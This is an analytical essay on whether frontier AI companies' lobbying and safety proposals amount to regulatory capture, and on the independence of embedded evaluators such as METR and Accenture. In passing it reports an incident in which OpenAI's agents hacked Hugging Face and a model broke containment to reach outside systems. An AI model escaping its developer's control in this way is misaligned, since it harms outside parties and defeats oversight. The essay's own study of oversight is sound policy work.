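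Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a planned state regulator from the bill and to have the state act mainly against companies whose carelessness had caused harm, instead of policing their plans beforehand. Legislators accepted part of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

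This fits poorly with capture that entrenches incumbents, because three of the largest incumbents sided with startup investors. Anthropic's requests also weakened the bill, and its final support was lukewarm.

Yew and Judge argue that the companies treat their tests as good enough for the public to trust the companies, but too immature for the government to make compulsory, so a law always has to wait for more research. Amodei's letter said the science of testing AI models was so new that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the American government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent", and that officials should help to improve them. Yet the same companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies.

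They are careful not to claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. They show how safety research can help delay regulation, but don't trace any weakened clause in SB 1047 to this argument. The argument may also be correct. If a law had required the tests used in 2024, companies might still be running them on models too advanced for them. In June 2026, Amodei again warned against fixing requirements too early, this time in an essay that called for mandatory testing. The warning is more suspicious when a company proposes no binding rules instead.

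By the time SB 53 came up in 2025, its sponsor had dropped the audits and most of the liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. Trade groups such as Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have weakened California's law for every company that qualified. It might also have slightly favoured the leading companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had federal agreements and a new competitor would have had to negotiate one.

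### The campaign for pre-emption

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google separately asked the White House to support overriding state laws on frontier models. In return, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, although he had asked for a licensing requirement in 2023.

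The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, criticized the ban in the New York Times, writing that without a federal plan it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. He wanted Congress to set a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

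The companies and their investors then put money into elections. a16z had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, and a person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and campaigned for light national rules. Meta set up its own groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws.

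Meta put $65 million into politics and later took back $25 million, according to a reporter quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Mowshowitz thought this showed that opponents of regulation were losing ground. He may be right, but Meta could have had other reasons for withdrawing the money, and the remaining $40 million is still twice what Anthropic gave Public First Action.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of this period, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. Birhane and colleagues searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a collection shared among researchers, and counted 249 instances. The most common justification they found for the companies' behaviour was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared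 in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15.

The number 249 doesn't support Birhane and colleagues' conclusion that this is an emergency, and they say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled their disagreements by discussion. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those from the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters.

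The list also has a gap that matters for the dispute about tiered regimes. It includes recruiting small companies to oppose a policy, but has no separate entry for a large company asking for stricter rules to burden its competitors. The study was therefore much better suited to finding weakening capture than entrenching capture. The Reuters articles also stop in March 2025, before SB 53 passed and before Anthropic or OpenAI made any of their 2026 proposals for stricter rules.

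In September 2026, two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its public position again and called for mandatory national safety rules. This was much closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In June it published its framework, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the framework would revive accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. When Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October, most advocates of regulation made the opposite complaint.

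The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, give independent evaluators access, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Two other provisions caused most of the anger.

The first request is for federal law to pre-empt state law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had supported recent state transparency laws, and that Congress should not override state law unless it also passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

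The second is the power to block a model. The government could use it only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

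The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 2 per cent chance of helping somebody to kill 10,000 people within the next year. (The figures are invented.) The expected number of deaths is

0.02 × 10,000 = 200,

four times the number in the bill. A judge could still refuse to block the model, because nobody could name an attack that was about to happen. Dangers from AI models will often look like this before a disaster, so the power might be hardest to use when it would do most good.

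Under this bill, the government could not block a model that might kill only a few people, but the model's developer would still have to publish reports, give evaluators access and answer in court for any damage. Mother Jones therefore overstates the bill's limits when it suggests that the government could not regulate such a model.

### "Harder than under existing law"

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had campaigned for California's laws, thought the bill would leave the public less protected than it is now. In comments collected by thezvi, he objected to the combination of pre-emption and the blocking power. State courts can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but Calvin read the draft as taking away their power to suspend an AI model and leaving it only to the federal government.

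According to Calvin, the head of the federal agency would then have to explain in detail why nothing milder could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give that explanation no special weight. The bill would also tell the judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, but not the harm of failing to issue one. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

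This is the most serious criticism of the draft because it applies regardless of what anyone at Anthropic intended. Its strength depends on how easily a state court could stop a frontier model today, which nobody knows. Courts may soon settle that question, since eight states were asking them to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's draft bill had stronger pre-emption, more transparency and weaker enforcement than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. He had disliked the pre-emption in the July bill too, writing in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) that Congress would have to offer a lot in return for making it permanent. The Hugging Face attack and a general move towards stricter rules had followed since July, so he saw no reason for a safety company to offer less. He was also suspicious of the timing, because Republicans still controlled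 Congress but seemed likely to lose at least one chamber in November. The weeks before the new members took their seats could be the last chance to override the state laws.

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, applied Anthropic's own standard that pre-emption is acceptable only in return for a federal law as strong as the June framework. He argued that the draft therefore shouldn't pre-empt any state laws, because it was weaker than the framework and in some places weaker than state law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who with Dean Ball had proposed the spending test for frontier companies, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

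Charlie Bullock was less critical at first. He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for offering a fairly reasonable bill when other frontier companies had offered none. He agreed that the bill's emergency power was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, and thought fear of a hostile president might explain that too.

Anthropic had good reason to worry about that. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government used export controls to force the June suspension. A company with that experience might insist on a judge even if it sincerely wanted dangerous models stopped.

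Fear of the president does not explain the pre-emption clause, though, because taking power from the states leaves more of it with the federal government, which had suspended Anthropic's models.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics within days, in a statement that thezvi reproduced. He said that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law that left the states free to add their own rules, so a bill without pre-emption might never pass. He compared pre-emption to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft would leave in place state laws protecting children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue under state common law.

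Cimino also promised that Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer is able to shut a model down. That was a real concession, but it also suggests that Calvin and the others had read the first version correctly, or at least that lawmakers could have read it the same way.

He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard for using it must not be impossible to meet. He likened the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that under the workplace law a judge can order an employer to stop before hearing the employer's side. He thought courts needed to be able to act at least that quickly on AI, because a catastrophe can't be reversed the way a mistaken order to close a factory can.

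Cimino added that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This seems to conflict with a clause that stops every other agency from halting a model. If he is right, the government could repeat its June suspension, and the clause would protect Anthropic less than it seems to. Otherwise, the bill would remove the fastest tool the government has used so far.

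He defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion by saying that they came from California law. They did come from California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the catastrophes that a company must plan for. A high threshold matters less there, because a plan for large disasters will usually help with smaller ones. Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds to determine when the government may step in, so the government could not step in over smaller disasters.

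Mowshowitz seems to be mistaken in one of his complaints, that the thresholds would let a company avoid reporting an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Cimino said the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as happened in that attack. He also pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement on older proposals.

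### What changed by 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for much more than the draft had. The main points can be compared using Diario TI, Mynavi News and the October reports.

| | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal law is a minimum; states may go further in many areas |
| Reason to block a model | Imminent risk of a catastrophe above fixed figures | Unacceptable risk to society, or ability that has outgrown safety |
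| Who blocks it | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under clear procedures |
| Outside testers | Registered with the government | Government agencies or bodies they license |
| Liability | State common law stays | Stays, even for companies that obey the rules |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers | Companies at or near the frontier |

The last two rows hardly changed, but they still matter for the capture argument. Amodei wants a company to remain liable for carelessness even if it has followed every rule, so he is not asking for the legal protection that would be worth most to the largest companies.

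The first row, on pre-emption, changed most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz also understood Amodei to oppose broad pre-emption. The phrase "in many areas" leaves room for narrow pre-emption, and Anthropic had also called its October clause narrow. A new draft would have to specify which state laws would remain in force.

Amodei also proposed requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which Amodei admits is far shorter. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps slow Anthropic but not its competitors, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the essay is. But Anthropic calls them experiments and can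 end them at any time.

The criticism probably contributed to Anthropic's change of position, since Cimino promised revisions before the election. Democrats, who had mostly resisted pre-emption, then won both chambers, so by the end of November Anthropic gave up little by no longer asking for it. Diario TI reported that Bullock, who had praised the October draft, now said Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight regardless of what its essays proposed.

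Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's plan for limiting superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay. It relied on standards that companies would agree on among themselves and gave the government no specific role. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules in September, and might say the two proposals cover different problems. But at the end of November the two leading companies disagreed about whether the state or the industry should control the pace of development, which makes it harder to treat them as a cartel with one plan.

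### Which kind of capture fits?

Most of what the companies did about specific proposals fits weakening capture better than entrenching capture. OpenAI sought lighter treatment in Europe, the largest developers opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z pushed for a national approach with lighter rules. Companies of different sizes were often on the same side.

Wei and colleagues call industry influence capture only when it leads to a policy that harms the public. The ten-year ban doesn't meet that standard because it failed. The veto of SB 1047 might, but only if the bill was good and lobbying caused the veto. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that a law based on model size could miss dangerous smaller models.

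The evidence for regulatory capture that entrenches incumbents is mainly proposals that no legislature has voted on. The clearest example is the licence Altman proposed in 2023. The proposal in Amodei's November essay would also give officials power over who may train a frontier model. Either proposal could block a challenger, but only if Congress made it law.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits neither kind well. The law added some costs for Anthropic and almost none for small developers. It may have forced larger rivals to match what Anthropic was already doing, the motive the former staffer described, but those rivals were incumbents too.

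The October draft contains some of both kinds of capture. Its audits would burden a smaller covered company more than Anthropic. But the pre-emption clause would spare every frontier developer from state rules, and the high bar for blocking models would mostly protect companies whose models are dangerous enough for the government to want to block them. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain more from these two provisions than from a challenger having to pay for audits. The draft therefore looks more like capture that weakens rules, though Anthropic's fear of the executive branch was understandable.

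### Who benefits from the accusation?

A company that wants no rules can also accuse others of regulatory capture. The accusation lets an investor with a stake in the outcome appear to defend small businesses against powerful incumbents, and it makes any company that supports a law look guilty. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those that seem to serve the accuser. Their examples include statements by a16z and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Both a16z and Meta opposed SB 1047.

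The accusation can be true even though a16z has money at stake. Dismissing every accuser with a financial interest would be as lazy as dismissing Anthropic for the same reason. a16z invests in startups, so it would notice early if a law hurt them, and an audit costs the same whoever complains about it.

What accusers ask for can help readers assess a claim of regulatory capture. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to add exceptions for open-source models to SB 1047, according to Yew and Judge. That request served Meta, which published its models' weights, but legislators could judge it on its merits and accept part of it. Someone who thinks a law protects incumbents could likewise ask for a higher threshold or heavier duties on the leading developers. The ten-year ban, by contrast, would have removed state rules for all developers, including the largest,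 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those rules favour the largest developers.

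## Can auditors and regulators be captured even if the tiers are sound?

A law with well-placed thresholds can still fail if the auditors and regulators who judge compliance come to depend on the companies they inspect. The strictest duties then become a formality for the leading developers, while a challenger without the same connections may have to meet them in full.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. According to the blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a federal investigation found that staff of the agency overseeing offshore drilling had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency. AI evaluators probably won't take bribes, but legal and often friendly dealings with AI companies can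 still bias them in the companies' favour.

### How evaluators come to depend on developers

An official who wants to know how a frontier model behaved in training has to ask the developer. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this dependence can lead to capture without corruption.

Companies could also overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal rules and requests for information about AI, and found few. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study did not measure which comments persuaded officials, and it cites earlier research in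 which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Public comments also don't capture private meetings, where a developer's engineers can explain a model to an official.

Fees make an evaluator depend on developers more directly. Suppose an evaluator earns $50 million a year from five developers in equal fees. If a harsh report loses it one client, it loses $10 million, a fifth of its income. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients paying equal fees would lose 0.1 per cent. But a large client list doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen had many clients and still approved the false accounts of Enron, which paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

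Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they inspect, or may have worked there already. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding the nonprofit evaluator METR, which she says struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A strict ban on evaluators working for AI companies before or after their evaluation jobs would leave very few candidates.

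Finally, the leading developers' practices can become requirements for every developer. METR says that it prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. An evaluator in that position partly judges companies by a method it helped design. If a law required every developer to accommodate evaluators the way Anthropic does, a challenger with 50 employees might have to provide the same desks, tools and staff time.

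Most regulation is open to capture, but Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, powerful incumbents can exploit these rules for economic or political advantage, and the captured rules can themselves cause harms and injustices.

There is a good case that they can be. If an aviation regulator becomes lax, planes eventually crash. But a regulator guarding against a rare catastrophe may see nothing for years, and until the disaster a lenient evaluator looks much like a good one. A safety bill is also hard to oppose, which helps Yandle's bootleggers hide their self-interest. On the other hand, AI companies work under unusually close public attention. Hostile experts criticized Anthropic's draft bill in detail within days. They are less likely to do that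 for the twentieth revision of a testing manual, so Metcalf's worry seems strongest there.

### Is METR on Anthropic's payroll?

Amodei's September 2026 essay named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Two days later the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed on X that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." Bass (2026) traced the money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, to the Good Ventures Foundation and then to organisations that fund METR. He argued that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not harm Anthropic without risking its own funding.

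Moskovitz's shares are real. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's analysis, cites Forbes reporting that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, the most it could be worth is

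0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

Bass treats this upper limit as a minimum. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds the shares and said he gets no personal benefit from them.

The link between that foundation and METR is disputed. The American Conservative states that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR, but gives no amount or date. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. METR's current list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors.

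The word "payroll" is unsupported for METR, which says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work. A donor's shares in Anthropic can give METR a reason to go easy on the company, but that is a much weaker tie than a salary.

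Critics also point to confirmed personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure approvingly but thinks it understates the problem. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

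METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite these ties. In a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of a risk report in October but affirmed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator might have overlooked such faults, but these criticisms aren't a hard test of independence because neither would have stopped Anthropic from launching a product.

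METR's terms have also improved. In 2023 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements and asked people not to say that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR let companies decide which non-public evidence it could publish but gave them no editorial control. Then on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

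That weakens part of Gyges's argument, which he published a month earlier, but doesn't answer his main objection. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. An evaluator that wants to keep working with a developer therefore has a reason to be tactful, regardless of who funds it.

### Other evaluators and their rules

METR is stricter about money than some of its peers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unconditional donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. This is a far more direct financial tie than any that critics have shown for METR, yet METR has attracted most of the accusations.

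Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard allows serious conflicts of interest. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. He illustrates this with a man who gives his shares to his sister, evaluates the company they founded, and receives a lucrative job offer from her halfway through. Transluce's disclosures show that an evaluator can reveal more than he thinks the standard demands, but the least careful evaluators will meet only the minimum requirements, which are what he criticizes.

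### Did Anthropic pay Accenture $1 billion?

On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would also place evaluators inside it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over that period, but the announcement does not say how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture, so the magazine's figure is unsupported.

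The underlying charge, that Anthropic pays its own evaluator, is confirmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may hire other evaluators.

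Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was too dangerous to sell, their colleagues would lose work.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first requirement, but nothing published suggests that its payment depends on its findings.

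### Who can dismiss the evaluator?

The main proposals differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who can end the arrangement. The row on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, shows how a close copy of it would work for AI.

| Institution | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester, such as CAISI | The administration | Taxpayers | The administration; Congress can cut the budget |
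| Licensed private bodies, in Ball's design | The developer, from a list that a government commission licenses | Private sources | The developer, by switching; the commission, by revoking the licence |
| Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic for Accenture; METR's donors for METR | Anthropic |
| Body modelled on FINRA | A board of public and industry members | Member companies, through compulsory fees | The board; a government overseer can remove officers |

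A **government tester** doesn't need a developer's money, and no developer can fire it. Ball still thinks a single regulator would be a mistake, because AI threatens lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a central agency would give them all one place to lobby for rules that make AI less useful. Congress might also underfund the agency. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and hasn't received the money it needs, even though the controls have often had support from both parties. An understaffed agency would rely even more on what developers told it.

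Ball proposes instead that a government commission license several **private regulators**. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulators would compete on cost and methods, and some might specialise in startups or open-weight models, which could help challengers. Ball took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" co-written by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and discloses this connection.

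The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a regulator's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection. Suppose that protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer, and that a lenient regulator would save it $5 million a year in safeguards. If losing the licence costs the developer one year's protection, choosing the lenient regulator pays only when the yearly chance of revocation is below

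$5 million / $100 million = 5%.

This would work if developers believed the threat, but they might not if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the same regulator. Revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate, just as governments hesitate to let large banks fail. The threat seems more convincing with ten regulators than with two. Revocation would also remove protection from a small developer that had done nothing wrong, and Ball himself calls the mechanism blunt.

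**Embedded evaluators** see far more than a visiting auditor. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison omits the most important feature of bank inspectors, that they work for the government and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic has three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

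Employees also have to be willing to talk to these evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to speak, as Balesni says his former colleagues now are.

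Sacks's "DMV for AI" refers to the body Hassabis proposed, which is modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by brokers, but public members outnumber industry members on its board, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks as calling the "self" in the AI version "a total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He compared the proposed body to the agencies that take years to approve drugs and aircraft.

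If Sacks is right that the companies wouldn't really control the body, they would have to capture it some other way, such as by supplying most of its experts. FINRA's funding model would also be weaker in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget. A body with five members would get about a fifth of its income from each. The fees would be compulsory, which helps, but members could still lobby together for a smaller budget.

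### Which safeguards work?

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private firms to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

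Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was actually emitting. Under the new system, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. This is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment or pooled fees would achieve alone. Emissions are also easier to check than AI evaluations, because a second team can measure a chimney's smoke again, while no instrument can settle the matter if two honest evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

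Random assignment would do less in a market this small. With four qualified evaluators, each would inspect a given developer about once every four years, and evaluators and developers would all know each other. It would still stop a developer from shopping for a friendly evaluator. Pooled fees look easier to adopt, since Anthropic says it favours them and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes listed American companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors. Neither measure removes evaluators' fear of losing access, which Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address. Lawmakers would have to legally require developers to give access, so that they couldn't withdraw it after a bad report.

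The evidence on **job moves** is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. The results may differ because the analysts went to work for the companies they had judged. If so, barring evaluators from joining a developer they recently evaluated would provide most of the benefit, and a general ban on industry jobs would mainly worsen the shortage of evaluators. Ball suggests several possibilities, which he does not present as tested remedies: requiring staff to sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked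 in the industry off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of such people on the staff.

**Published methods** let outsiders check an evaluator's reasoning and help a challenger know what to expect, even if some test questions stay secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic has a useful compromise on redactions that lets METR describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

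FINRA's board is a model for giving smaller competitors a say. Its by-laws reserve three seats for small firms and three for large ones, so the largest brokers can't hold all the industry seats. An AI oversight body could reserve seats for developers below the threshold and for members of the public. Consultation alone is a weaker safeguard. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

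**Judicial review** can correct a regulator's mistakes, as it did for MetLife, and the prospect of it makes officials write down their reasons. But a startup that can't afford years of litigation, as MetLife could, may have to accept a bad decision. A developer that fails an evaluation has a reason to sue, while the people put at risk by a lenient evaluation may not know it happened. If only developers can sue, evaluators will learn that strict reports lead to lawsuits and lenient ones don't. Lawmakers could let competitors and public-interest groups challenge approvals on the same terms, though an incumbent could then use that right to delay a challenger's model.

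## What evidence would tell favouritism from good governance

Lobbying records and evaluators' finances can make capture look likely without proving it. In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- describe the public interest in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
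- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

*Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the third chapter of Carpenter and Moss (2014), explains why they ask for so much evidence. Researchers have often found that agencies' decisions match what the industry wants, but this can have innocent causes. The industry and the public may want the same thing, or a regulator may have good reason to treat some kinds of company differently.

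In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Many later writers blamed the stations' quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter recount in the book's conclusion that Moss and a co-author reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of this influence. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers.

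Hardly any allegation of capture meets the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the American airline board comes closest, and they doubt even that case. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, so failing to prove that a law is a product of capture does not show that it is free of it.

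In a post that ProMarket republished, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest as the purpose Congress wrote into the statute, then asking whether the agency has served it. This works well for an agency that applies a law but less well for AI, because Sacks accuses the companies of shaping the law itself, and a company that shapes a law can also shape its stated purpose. A separate test would be whether the law makes catastrophes less likely without imposing unreasonable burdens, including harm to competition. Finding that a law's audits never lead a developer to change anything, for instance, could show that the law fails this test.

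### Why gain and motive cannot settle it

Stigler thought economists could infer a law's purpose from its results. In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll saw the danger in this, because every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, along with an organisation that represents them.

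Carpenter and Moss give an example from the cotton industry, where American rules limited the dust that workers breathed in. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he presumed that the cost of complying kept newcomers out. But the rules might also have survived because federal rules are hard to repeal, or because the public liked them. Similarly, if OpenAI, which tried to soften California's SB 53, never asks for its repeal, that will not prove that the law shields OpenAI from competitors.

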